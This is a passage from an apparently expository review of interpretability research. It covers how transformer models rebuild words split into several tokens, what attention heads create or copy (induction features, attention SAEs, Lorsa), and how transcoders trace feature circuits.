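In the first kind of pair, both words end in the same piece, so the last position starts from the same embedding in both runs. Any difference that arises there must come from the first piece, and only through attention. In the second kind, both words start with the same piece, so attention draws on the same first piece in both runs. If the outcomes differ, the difference must come from how the model processes the second piece.

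They then used activation patching, which means copying an internal activation from one run of a model into another to see what it causes. For example, they ran the model on po|or and saved the output of layer 1's attention at the second piece. They ran it again on err|or, replaced the same output with the saved one, and let the rest of the computation proceed. Then they measured how closely the vector at layer 30 resembled the one for "poor". A score of 0% means that it's no closer than without the patch (a cosine similarity of about 0.43), and 100% means that it's as close as in the successful run (about 0.95).

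The table gives averages over more than 6,000 pairs of each kind.

| Copied activation, at the second piece | First piece differs | Second piece differs |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 attention output | 53% | 1% |
| Layer 1 MLP output | less than 28% | 53% |

When the first piece differs, layer 1's attention has the largest effect of any single sublayer. Copying an output from layer 0 has no effect, although attention in that layer could also have read the first piece. When the second piece differs, an attention patch has almost nothing to transfer, because the two runs' attention outputs already have an average cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.74 when the first piece differs.

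The patches also made the model's top prediction match the one for the successful word more often. The attention patch raised the match rate from 3.5% to 27.6%, and the MLP patch raised it from 1.9% to 26.8%. Patches taken from unrelated words had almost no effect, so not just any disturbance of layer 1 would have helped.

The attention result strongly suggests that the model depends on what attention transmits. But the 53% doesn't measure how much of the combining attention itself does, because the layer 1 MLP and all later layers run on the patched stream and may do all of it.

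The MLP result is more ambiguous. It could mean that the MLP composes the word, as Busigin and Pinter interpret it, or that the MLP merely re-encodes "lder". The failed run contains "od" where the successful one contains "lder", so a patch carrying only "lder" would still supply something missing, and later layers could then join it to "fo". A sharper control would patch in the MLP output from a word such as ho|lder, which has the same second piece after a different first one. If that worked nearly as well, the patch would be transferring the piece rather than the word.

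Other results suggest that the MLPs do more than re-encode the last piece. When only the first piece differs, copying the MLP output of layer 2 closes 28% of the gap, so this output must also depend on the first piece. Setting the layer 1 MLP output at the second piece to zero lowers canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78. That is still far above the failed splits in the examples, so layer 1 can't be the only place where the pieces are joined. Removing layer 0's MLP output lowers canonicity by a similar amount, but removing any one MLP after layer 3 has little effect.

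### What attention transmits

Most of the attention effect comes from three of the layer's 32 heads. Patching head 27 alone closes 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closes 7%. Patching all three closes 39%, well above the sum of 24%, so the heads work jointly.

Within these heads, nearly all of the effect comes from the value vectors at the first piece, which determine what a head copies. Patching the queries, keys or attention patterns, which determine where it attends, makes almost no difference. If the attention pattern is practically the same in both runs, the heads are only copying information about the first piece to the second position, which doesn't make anything readable that wasn't already.

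Busigin and Pinter also found that the three heads' outputs point slightly towards the embedding of the whole word, which they describe as a small nudge. The mean cosine between the outputs and that embedding is 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Two random directions in Llama 2's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so 0.053 is above chance but very small. Only about 0.3% of the output's squared length lies along the word's embedding at that angle. How far the outputs point towards the embedding moderately predicts whether the split succeeds, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

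The cosine might understate what attention writes, since early layers need not represent words in the same directions as the embeddings do. Pairs of words that share a first piece, such as "folder" and "food", are better evidence. Head 27 writes almost exactly the same vector for both words in a pair, with an average cosine of 0.998 between the two runs, so its output can give the MLP the first piece but can't identify the whole word.

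Attention also draws on the previous token in ordinary text, so Busigin and Pinter tested the same patch on ordinary word pairs. They used 1,000 two-word sequences and paired those that share a second word, such as "the cat" and "a cat". Because "the cat" has no single-token reference, for this comparison they measured similarity to the successful run's own vector at layer 30. The patch closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary pairs and 50.8% for split words.

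This shows that layer 1 attention matters much more when the two tokens form one word. Some of the difference may come from the choice of pairs, though, because "the" changes the meaning of "cat" far less than "po" changes the meaning of "or". Compound words like "social security" would be a useful intermediate case, because each half is a word but the pair means something that neither half does. If layer 1 attention had a large effect there too, we should think of the mechanism as handling common combinations of tokens in general.

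### Longer words

For words of three to six pieces, Busigin and Pinter used pairs in which only the first piece differs, such as ant|ic|ipa|tion and part|ic|ipa|tion. This is the hardest case because the information has to travel the furthest. They copied the whole residual stream at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one, one layer at a time, and recorded the layer at which the patch closed 80% of the gap. This was layer 2 for two-piece words, layer 5 for three-piece words, and layer 6 for six-piece words. After the third piece, each further piece added less than one layer.

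Distance matters as well as length. In three-piece words where only the middle piece differed, the patch reached 80% at layer 3 instead of layer 5.

The middle positions seem to pass the information along. To test this, Busigin and Pinter took a successful run and replaced its residual stream at the middle pieces with the failed run's. The middle pieces are identical in the two words, so any harm must come from what those positions had picked up about the first piece. At each position, the replacement had an effect only within a window of two or three layers, and this window was about one layer deeper at each successive position. Replacing the stream at all the middle positions at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words.

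These drops are larger than they look, because complete failure would probably produce a drop of only about half. Even a failed two-piece run has a similarity of 0.43 with the successful word. In the five-piece words, the joint drop was 1.6 times the sum of the separate drops. The positions therefore partly compensate for one another when only one is corrupted, which may explain why joining extra pieces takes so little additional depth.

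It's less clear whether the middle positions forward the first piece unchanged or join it to their own piece first. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) found signs of joining. Working mainly with Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, they decoded vectors from inside a word with a method based on Kaplan and colleagues'. In "Layla", which the tokenizer splits into L|ay|la, they could read "Lay" at the middle piece in the first layer and "Layla" at the last piece in the fifth. They report the same progressive merging in several languages, including English and Gujarati. If Llama 2 does this too, it builds a long word through a series of joins, each with its own attention step and MLP step.

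The 80% mark shows when the last position has received enough information, which may be before it has formed the word. If the stream at layer 2 contained "po" and "or" side by side, copying it would close most of the gap, because later layers would still join them. This helps explain why Kaplan and colleagues report later depths. They could rarely decode natural multi-token words before layers 3 or 4, and did best around layers 5 to 7. When they compared the stream at the last piece of an artificially split word with all the input embeddings, the original word was not reliably the closest match until layer 8. Together, the two studies suggest that the model brings the pieces together by layer 2 and refines the result for several more layers.

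Busigin and Pinter also found that they could predict from layer 2 whether a split would succeed. They took the average layer 2 vector of the most successful fifth of splits, subtracted the average of the least successful fifth, and used the difference as a linear probe. It separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.94, though leaving out the middle 60% of splits makes the task easier. Some of the probe's accuracy may also come from detecting last pieces that are common in failed splits. Several of the failed splits that the paper lists end in a single letter, such as show|n and corpo|r. The test keeps different splits of one word together, but words that share a last piece can appear in both the training and test data.

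### The same two stages in twelve models

Busigin and Pinter repeated the main tests on twelve models from eight families. In every model, the last position first reads from the earlier piece, and the MLPs whose outputs matter most come during or just after the layers where this happens, as the two-stage account predicts. The number of layers involved varies widely with how the model represents position.

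The twelve models encode position in three ways. Rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates the query and key vectors so that attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from the scores that grows with distance. Models with learned absolute positions, such as GPT-2, add a trained vector for each position to the token embeddings. The table gives the layer at which copying the residual stream at the word's last piece closes 80% of the gap.

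| Position method | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | GPT-J 6B, Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2 2B, three Pythia models | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM 7B1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | GPT-2 Large and XL, GPT-Neo 1.3B, two OPT models | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

Twelve models is a small sample, and models that share a position method tend to share other design choices. But Busigin and Pinter show that none of size, depth, tokenizer, activation function or training data separates the groups. The closest comparison is between GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which have the same training data, tokenizer and activation function. GPT-J reaches 80% at layer 1 and GPT-Neo at layer 5. GPT-J's larger size is unlikely to be the reason, since the larger of the two OPT models takes more layers than the smaller one.

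Busigin and Pinter suggest, but haven't tested, that a head with direct access to relative position can pick out the previous token sharply in one step, while a model with absolute positions must first compute which token that is. The weights of GPT-2 small raise some doubt about this, because Kamoda and colleagues found heads in its first layer that favour both nearby tokens and likely partners. Perhaps these heads spread their attention over too many nearby tokens to transmit a clean signal. GPT-2 small was not among the twelve models, so nobody has yet compared the weights and the patching results on the same network.

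The two-stage account must also differ slightly in Pythia, because each layer's attention and MLP run in parallel. Gurnee and colleagues note that this design rules out compound-word neurons in layer 0, where the MLP receives only the current token. Only the MLP of a later layer can detect the whole word.

### Does the MLP retrieve words or compose them?

Kaplan and colleagues say that the MLP retrieves the word. Their main evidence is an experiment on derived words such as "eating", which they split into eat|ing. They compared each MLP's output at the last piece with the model's input embeddings and removed the outputs whose closest match was the whole word. This affected only about 5% of layers, but the share of cases in which the whole word was the closest match to the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of MLP outputs at random had little effect.

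Part of this drop follows from arithmetic, as it did when Laptev and colleagues removed matched features in Gemma. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, in which they asked the model for the capital of a country whose name they had split in two. Its accuracy was 88% with nothing removed, 74% after random removals, and 41% after removal of the outputs that matched the country's name. The model therefore uses these outputs to identify the country. Both experiments are good evidence that MLPs write the word, but neither shows how they determine which word to write.

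Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP composes the word continuously. They multiplied the layer 1 MLP's output at the second piece by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at a factor of 1, then declined. They conclude that the absence of a threshold or sudden step rules out discrete retrieval from a table of stored words.

That conclusion seems too strong. Suppose the MLP were a perfect lookup table that returned a stored vector v for "poor". Multiplying its output by α would add αv to the stream, which would still turn smoothly towards v as α grew. Scaling the output therefore tests how later layers respond to the MLP, not how the MLP computes its output. A more informative experiment would scale the input, for instance by gradually strengthening the signal from layer 1's attention. The output of a lookup table should then switch abruptly from one word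 to another, while that of a continuous composition should change smoothly.

The two sides may also be closer than their wording suggests. Kaplan and colleagues describe the inner lexicon as "soft", in contrast to a key-value dictionary. They think that several vectors combine to form a word and that a model may store the same word in more than one layer. The compound-word neurons fit this description, because each one responds to many phrases and only the neurons' sum identifies a particular pair.

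The more important difference is whether the model needs to have learned the particular word. A general rule for joining pieces, unlike a store of words, should work on combinations not seen in training. Several findings suggest that familiarity matters. Kaplan and colleagues made nonwords by shuffling the pieces of real words. At layer 13, a simple classifier using the last piece's vector distinguished the nonwords from real words with 89% accuracy. Accuracy was only 61% with the second-to-last piece, where the word was still incomplete, so the classifier is unlikely to have relied only on which pieces tend to occur together.

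Evidence from names also favours storage, at least for famous names. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) identifies early-layer MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that respond selectively to one person or thing. Suppressing such a neuron made the model lose access to facts about that entity, and activating a single neuron was often enough to make the model recall them. The effect was common but not universal, and clearest for popular entities. Names may differ from ordinary words here, since a name gives few clues to the facts about what it names.

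Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, tested whether adding the vectors of a word's pieces gives the vector of the whole word, up to a rotation. They passed two pieces through a model separately, added the resulting vectors, and fitted a single rotation from these sums to whole-word vectors. They then checked on 687 new words whether each rotated sum was closest to the correct word's vector. In Gemma 2, addition worked well at most depths. In Llama 3 and 3.1, it worked moderately well for the embeddings but failed almost immediately after them, which they attribute to nonlinear composition or memorisation. When they passed both pieces through together, the sums matched much better in Llama's middle layers. We'd expect this if the last piece's vector already represents the word by then.

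Mehta and colleagues interpret the partial words they found as evidence that the lexicon is compositional. The appearance of "Lay" before "Layla" suggests that the model builds words in steps, but "Lay" is also a common word, and a model could retrieve each intermediate form from memory.

The choice of test words could account for some of the disagreement. The split po|or would almost never have appeared in Llama 2's training data, because its tokenizer turns "poor" into one token, whereas "northeastern" is always split into the same four pieces. Artificial splits may therefore show how the model handles unfamiliar input, while natural ones are splits it could have memorised. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) found that models given text split into single characters internally rebuilt many of the usual tokens, with recovery scores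 between 51.1 and 96.8 depending on the model and dataset. These tokens are familiar from training even if the splits are not, so both a spelling rule and a memory of words could contribute.

Whether the model stores the word or composes it from its pieces makes little difference to where the word first becomes readable. In either case, the model has to respond to a particular pair of pieces, so a fixed attention pattern could not produce the word.

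### Words without a token of their own

Canonicity requires a single-token version of every word, so Busigin and Pinter leave rare words, technical terms and most names out of their experiments. They say it remains open whether the same mechanism handles these. The findings on natural multi-token words are encouraging, since both erasure and successful decoding occur at the last piece in early layers. Kaplan and colleagues also found the attention pattern that the account predicts. In the earliest layers, the last piece of a natural two-token word attends to the first piece much more than a single-token word attends to the token before it, and in later layers it attends less. But nobody has used interventions to separate the contributions of attention and the MLP on natural words.

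This gap matters for the search for new features. When "poor" appears as a single token, its embedding is already in the residual stream at the model's input. An SAE on the input to layer 1 could therefore easily have a feature for "poor", and comparing decoder directions would then show nothing new when po|or activates it one layer later. A new direction is more likely for a word like "northeastern", which has no embedding of its own, but the patching experiments exclude such words.

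Busigin and Pinter also measured whole residual stream vectors, not SAE features. We don't know how many features a vector for "poor" would activate, or whether any of them would be specific to the word. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that early-layer features respond most often to single tokens, and later-layer features to two-token sequences. We'd expect roughly this order from detokenization, but the finding doesn't connect any feature to a sublayer.

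SAEs could even make the word seem to appear too early in the forward pass. After layer 1's attention writes its signal, the stream at "or" contains information about both pieces, and an SAE trained at that point could merge them into a single unit for po|or. The subtraction test that Droste and colleagues ran on Pythia would show whether such a unit already fires without the MLP's output.

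## Induction features and what attention can create

In the split-word experiments, the attention heads seemed only to copy the first piece of a word to the last, and their attention patterns hardly differed between the runs. But a head computes its attention pattern from the residual stream, and this computation can make new information linearly readable. Induction features are the best-studied example. They fire when the current token has occurred earlier in the text, and they predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Attention can therefore create features, although much of what it writes is copied.

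### Choosing where to look and what to copy

A head's query and key matrices determine where it attends, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies. How much position i attends to position j depends on the score

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

where the query q(i) is a linear function of the residual stream at i, the key k(j) is a linear function of the stream at j, and d is their length. A softmax turns the scores for position i into positive weights that add up to 1.

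The score multiplies information from two positions. If the query contains a feature a and the key a feature b, each 0 or 1, a head can add an amount proportional to ab to the score, and ab is the AND of a and b. With one such pair for every token t in the vocabulary, the score becomes

Σₜ (the token at i is t) · (the token at j is t)

which is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Neither token's embedding contains this fact. Real heads can only approximate the sum, because their queries and keys have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens.

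The softmax passes the result on to the head's output. Suppose that position j gets a score of 10ab and that the only alternative is the first token of the text, which always scores 5 and from which the head copies nothing. The weight on j is then

A(i, j) = 1 / (1 + e^(5 − 10ab))

or 0.993 when a and b both hold and 0.007 otherwise. If the head copies a fixed vector w from position j, reading along w gives the AND almost exactly. No weighted sum of the two positions' old vectors could do this, for the same reason that none could in the toy MLP. By the stronger standard, then, attention can make a relation between two positions newly readable.

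The head still has to copy something from j to signal the match, so the signal always comes with some copied content. This makes it hard to say how much of an attention feature is new.

### What SAEs find in attention outputs

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, provided the first systematic evidence on what attention writes. They trained an SAE on the attention output of every layer of GPT-2 small, most with 24,576 units. Each SAE takes in the concatenated outputs of a layer's heads, before the model multiplies them by the output matrix. Each feature's decoder direction therefore has one segment per head, and the segment's norm shows roughly how much that head contributes to the feature.

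| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features active per token | 3 | 20 | 16 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 19 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 16 | 8 |
| Loss recovered (%) | 99 | 78 | 90 | 84 | 88 | 85 | 82 | 83 | 76 | 83 | 85 | 89 |
| Judged interpretable (%) | 97 | 87 | 97 | 77 | 97 | 80 | 77 | 70 | 60 | 77 | 80 | 63 |

The middle row measures fidelity by comparing the model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the attention output with its loss when that output is set to zero. A perfect reconstruction would score 100%. Setting the output to zero hurts the model's performance a lot, so the comparison is lenient, and Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers would prefer a different baseline.

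For the last row, two of the paper's authors inspected 30 random features per layer, excluding those that almost never fire. The average was 80%. With only 30 features per layer, most of the differences between layers could be chance. For example, the 95% confidence interval for layer 8 runs from 41% to 77%.

The study found three families of features in every model it examined: induction features; local context features, such as one for being inside a question that starts with "Which"; and high-level context features, such as one for text about pets. In GPT-2 small, it also found features for repeated tokens, for the next item in a sequence, and for names that are about to recur.

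One feature in layer 9 predicts "half" after a number followed by "and". This surprised the researchers, because the feature seems to need an AND of two neighbouring tokens, which they expected an MLP to compute. Queries and keys can also compute an AND, but one of the nine MLPs before layer 9's attention may have already done so.

### One induction feature, step by step

Suppose a text contains "blackboard", split into "black" and "board", and later "black" appears again. The usual account of induction has three steps:

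1. In an early layer, a head copies "black" to the position of "board". That position now holds both "this token is board" and "the previous token was black".
2. At the second "black", a head in a later layer has a query for positions whose previous token was "black". It matches the key at "board", so the head attends there.
3. The head copies "board" and writes it in a direction that makes "board" more likely as the next token.

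Kissane and colleagues studied a feature for this case in GELU-2L, a small two-layer model. Their SAE for the second layer's attention output has about 16,000 units, one of which fires when "board" should come next by induction.

They first checked that the feature doesn't simply predict "board". It does not fire at the end of a sentence about a student running her fingernails on a "chalk", even though the model confidently predicts "board" there. It does fire if "chalkboard" has already appeared in the sentence. In a repeated sequence of random tokens, it fires only where "board" is about to repeat.

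On ordinary text, nearly all of the feature's strong activations fit the pattern, but many weak ones don't. In a million tokens, it failed to fire in 68 cases where an earlier "board" had followed the same token. Kissane and colleagues checked them all by hand and judged that "board" was not the right prediction in any of them, often because the text contained stronger evidence for repeating another token.

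They also traced the feature's inputs. Before the SAE's ReLU, a feature's activation is a sum of contributions from each head and, with the attention pattern held fixed, from each earlier position. One head, already known as an induction head, accounts for 94% of the variance in this feature. When the feature fires strongly, over 99.9% of the variance comes from earlier "board" tokens. Removing the feature raises the model's loss, and 82% of the total increase comes from cases where "board" is the next token.

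There are hundreds of similar features, each for a different predicted token. Kissane and colleagues selected 586 that depend mainly on the same head and tested whether each one fires before repeats of its token but not before the first occurrence. Of these, 450 passed, compared with 3 of 500 features that depend little on the head. They estimate that the family makes up about 5% of the SAE's live features. This is another reason to doubt that features that first appear in attention are as rare as the Gemma results suggest, though a tiny model may not be representative.

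### Are induction features unique to attention?

Kissane and colleagues hypothesise that induction features are unique to attention layers, because they knew of none in earlier work on SAEs for MLPs. Their hypothesis combines two ideas, one much better supported than the other.

The matching most likely happens in attention. An MLP can't compare "black" with a "black" forty tokens earlier unless attention has already brought information about both to the same position. Researchers have also found induction heads in a two-layer model with no MLPs, where only attention could have computed the match.

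SAEs trained on MLP outputs might contain induction features, because once attention has written "board comes next" into the stream, an MLP can read it and write something similar. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic report some relevant evidence in *Progress on Attention*. They work with attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the model's prediction. The graphs are usually built from transcoders, which are wide, sparsely active networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. When Jermyn and colleagues added features from attention-output SAEs, the new features often resembled those already in the graph or were easy to guess from them.

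This suggests a good deal of overlap between what attention and MLPs write. But the remark is about attention features in general, and the researchers ask readers to treat the results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting. A direct test would be to run the check for repeated tokens on SAEs for the same model's MLP outputs.

### Replacing attention heads with thousands of small units

An attention-output SAE can show what attention wrote but not why the heads attended where they did. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, therefore replaced the attention sublayer itself. Their method, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), uses thousands of small heads, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. The activation of unit h at position i is

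zₕ(i) = Σⱼ Aₕ(i, j) (vₕ · x(j))

where Aₕ is the unit's attention pattern, x(j) is the residual stream at j, and vₕ is the direction the unit reads. The method keeps only the most active units at each position and adds up their outputs zₕ(i) oₕ, where oₕ is the direction a unit writes. Training minimises the squared difference from the original attention output.

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
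|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Units active per token | 64 | 128 |

Unlike an SAE, Lorsa has to compute the attention output from the sublayer's input, so each unit includes a rule for where to attend. Groups of 64 units in Pythia, or 128 in Llama, share the query and key weights that determine this rule. He and colleagues wanted smaller, separate rules, but accuracy fell sharply when they gave the queries and keys fewer dimensions than in the original heads.

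One unit in Pythia performs induction for the word "you". Its queries respond mainly to features for the current token, such as "thank" or "with". Its keys respond to features for the previous token, such as "the previous token was thank", and to the feature for "this token is you". It reads the direction for "you" and writes one that makes "you" more likely to come next. This single unit performs the equivalents of both the second and third steps in the "board" example.

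The "you" unit draws about equally on two of the original heads, both of which perform induction. Units spread over several heads are common in Pythia, but the paper's main text puts their share at about 25% and its appendix at about half. The appendix gives the full distribution and counts a unit as spread if no single head supplies 90% of it.

Other units perform induction for last names, abbreviations and Italian text. In Llama, He and colleagues found units for arithmetic. Given "36+62=", three units bring the first number to the last position: one responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to those ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. The units appear to copy properties of the number, so they are not examples of creation.

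He and colleagues also replaced every attention sublayer of a two-layer transformer with Lorsa and every MLP with a transcoder. This let them trace the whole induction circuit from unit to unit. They found no interesting circuits that involved transcoder features, which suggests that induction ran through attention alone. The model was too small to show much else. In the larger models, their early attempts to find units that feed the queries or keys of units in a later layer failed, so they have not shown the first step of induction there. Most Lorsa units also never became active.

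### How few features decide where a head attends

If attention creates features by matching queries to keys, particular features should strongly affect the attention pattern. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) looked for such features in the weights of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took each SAE feature's decoder direction, passed it through the query and key matrices of the next layer's heads, and computed the score for every pair of features. They then applied a softmax to each feature's scores, as if every position held exactly one feature.

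A "query specialist" is a feature that, in at least one head, gives more than 95% of its attention to only ten other features. A "key hub" is a feature that receives, on average, more than a quarter of the attention of the ten queries that attend to it most. Both kinds exist at every depth in all three models. In the Gemma models, their number rises and falls every two layers, matching the alternation between local and full attention. Llama, which doesn't alternate, shows no such pattern.

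Real positions hold many features at once, so Liu and Deng checked the predictions by removing features during a run. They compared each specialist or hub with another feature that fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length. Depending on the model and layer, removing a query specialist changed attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing its counterpart. Removing a key hub changed it 9 to 37 times as much. The largest ratios are partly due to how little the comparison features did. Even so, the results leave little doubt that some features steer attention, though they don't show what the heads then write.

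Where a head attends in a given case also seems to depend on few directions. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) split each head's combined query-key matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key. In the heads of Pythia-160M that they examined, between one and four of the 64 pairs were typically enough to explain why a head attended to one token more than the rest. When they rotated the directions at random, the attention no longer came from so few pairs.

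Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, asked how many attention links a model needs. They put an open-or-shut gate on every link between a query and a key, then trained existing models further to keep as few gates open as possible without exceeding a set loss. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, with a similarly small rise in loss.

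The sparser GPT-2 performs induction with far fewer components than the original model. The researchers gave it a row of letters followed by the same row with the last letter missing. Nine heads accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right letter, compared with 61 in the original. In attribution graphs, explaining 90% of a typical link between two features also took 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs in the sparse model.

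A few well-chosen links are enough for nearly the same predictions, but these results don't show that the original models relied on so few. The extra training changed the weights and may have moved computations elsewhere. Still, when a head in the sparse model has no links at most positions, the presence of a link carries information, much as the jump from 0.007 to 0.993 does in the toy example.

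### Copied content with a new label?

If we take the attention pattern as given, the "board" feature contains nothing new. Nearly all of its activation comes from an earlier "board" token. The head copies that token's vector and rotates it from "this token is board" to "board comes next", and rotating a vector doesn't make anything newly readable.

But the copied content can't explain when the feature fires. The vector at "board" depends only on that token and the ones before it, so it is the same whether the later token is "black" or "green". With "green", the feature should stop firing, even though "board" is still there to copy. The feature depends on the match between the two positions, which can't be computed from the earlier position alone.

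Kissane and colleagues found the same dependence in two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small. They took passages of the form ABC … AB, where induction predicts C, and replaced one A with a random token, so that only B still matched. One head's average attention to C fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other's remained at 0.43. The first head therefore needs at least two matching tokens before it copies C.

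Copying and matching can also combine into a fact that neither provides alone. GPT-2 small can complete "When John and Mary went shopping, John gave some milk to" with "Mary". Kissane and colleagues found three layer-5 attention features at the second "John" that matter for this completion. They fire on repeated tokens whose first occurrence came just before or just after "and". The head can copy the fact that the first "John" was next to "and", but linking that fact to the name at the current position requires matching the two "John" tokens.

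To test this reading, they swapped in attention outputs from sentences with different names and extra words but the same order around "and". The model kept 93% of its preference for the correct name. It kept 43% when the other sentences differed from the originals only in using "alongside" instead of "and".

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) provides the best evidence that attention can create a new feature from the match between two tokens' features. The researchers broke attention scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku into products of one query feature and one key feature. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, heads at the colour word's position read fairly generic features of "banana", but different heads do so in each case. In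 what the paper calls concordance heads, "yellow" and "banana" raise the attention score, while "red" and "banana" lower it. Discordance heads do the opposite. Concordance heads write a feature for plausible properties, and discordance heads write one for discordant statements.

Kamath and colleagues then changed only the query inputs to these heads, weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "No". The "banana" position comes before the colour, so it can't hold information about whether the two match. The same heads also seem to distinguish correct from incorrect sums. But this evidence comes from a handful of prompts, and the researchers don't yet know exactly what the heads copy from "banana".

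Jermyn and colleagues provide further, weaker evidence. If attention only relabelled existing content, features learned without regard to attention should describe its output about as well as features learned together with their attention patterns. The features learned without regard to attention did somewhat better when very few features could be active, but otherwise they did similarly or substantially worse, and they were harder to interpret. Jermyn and colleagues conclude that where a head attends and what it copies are probably linked.

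The sceptic has a stronger case with context features. For the feature that marks text about pets, a head can attend to earlier words like "dog" or "canine" from any later position, whatever token is there. Kissane and colleagues found that such words account for over 90% of the variance when the feature fires strongly. The feature doesn't seem to require a match between two particular tokens, so copying may explain all of it.

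## A feature for semicolons in citations in GPT-2 small

Even if a context feature contains only copied information, an MLP can combine that information with the current token into a compound concept, which applies only when several simpler concepts all apply. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, traced a feature of this kind in GPT-2 small that fires on semicolons inside academic citations, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Attention seems to bring the surname, the year and the opening parenthesis to the semicolon's position, and the MLP in layer 8 seems to respond to the combination. The evidence for these inputs is good, but it's much less clear that they are first combined in layer 8.

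### The transcoder

An SAE trained on an MLP's output shows what the MLP wrote but not what it was responding to. A transcoder links the two. It uses the same formulas as an SAE, except that x is now the MLP's input and the target is the MLP's output:

c = ReLU(Ex + p)

MLP(x) ≈ Dc + q

Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − (Dc + q)‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … )

A feature's encoder direction therefore lies in the MLP's input space, and its decoder direction lies in the MLP's output space. Each feature is in effect a rule that maps a pattern in the input to an addition to the residual stream.

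Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders with 32 features for every dimension of the residual stream, or 24,576 per layer in GPT-2 small. To check that transcoder features were interpretable, they judged 50 from a Pythia-410M transcoder and 50 from an SAE on the same MLP's input, without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the SAE's. This did not show whether the features match the units that the MLP itself uses. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested this in *Sparse Transformer*, using a small model with known MLP units. A transcoder recovered the units' output directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.47 for an SAE.

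### An activation times a fixed weight

Transcoders make it easy to calculate how much one feature contributes to another. Take a feature in a later layer with encoder direction e and offset p. Before the ReLU, its activation is e · x + p. Since x is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier sublayers, each of these contributes its own dot product with e. If we replace an earlier MLP with its transcoder, that MLP's output becomes a sum of decoder directions dₖ, each multiplied by its feature's activation cₖ. The contribution of feature k at the same position is then

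cₖ × (dₖ · e)

The activation cₖ depends on the text. The product dₖ · e depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every text. It is large when the earlier feature writes along the direction that the later feature detects.

As a made-up example, if a semicolon feature in layer 0 fires at 8 and its product with e is 0.5, it contributes 4 to the later feature. On a token that isn't a semicolon, it contributes nothing, but the connection of 0.5 remains in the weights.

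This is the main advantage over an earlier method, which traced SAE features by linearising the MLP. A feature of an SAE on the MLP's output depends on e · MLP(x). Near a given input, this is approximately a constant plus n · x, where n is the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each entry of x. Researchers could then treat n as an encoder direction at the MLP's input. But the gradient changes from one input to another, so a connection measured on one text may not hold on another. For example, the slopes of ReLU(a + b − 1) with respect to a and b are both 1 when a + b is slightly above 1, and both 0 when neither a nor b is present.

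In small models, gradients taken where a feature fires strongly point in similar directions, but they have little in common with gradients taken where it doesn't fire. Linearisation can also give misleading results about attention. For a feature that fires on the "'t" in words like "don't", it suggested that attention hardly mattered, but replacing the attention output with the output from another text changed the feature's activation considerably.

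Transcoders avoid the gradient because the only nonlinearity left between two features is the later feature's own ReLU. Dunefsky and colleagues treat the rescaling before each MLP as multiplication by a constant. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) build the attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* on essentially the same calculation. In their transcoders, a feature can write to the outputs of its own MLP and all later ones. They warn that the fixed weights are often harder to interpret than a graph for a particular prompt because of interference. Many directions share a limited space, so unrelated features can have sizeable products.

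### Following a feature through attention and back to tokens

In a citation, most of the relevant tokens are at other positions. With the attention pattern held fixed, the contribution of position j through one head to a later feature at position i is

A(i, j) × (Mᵀe · x(j))

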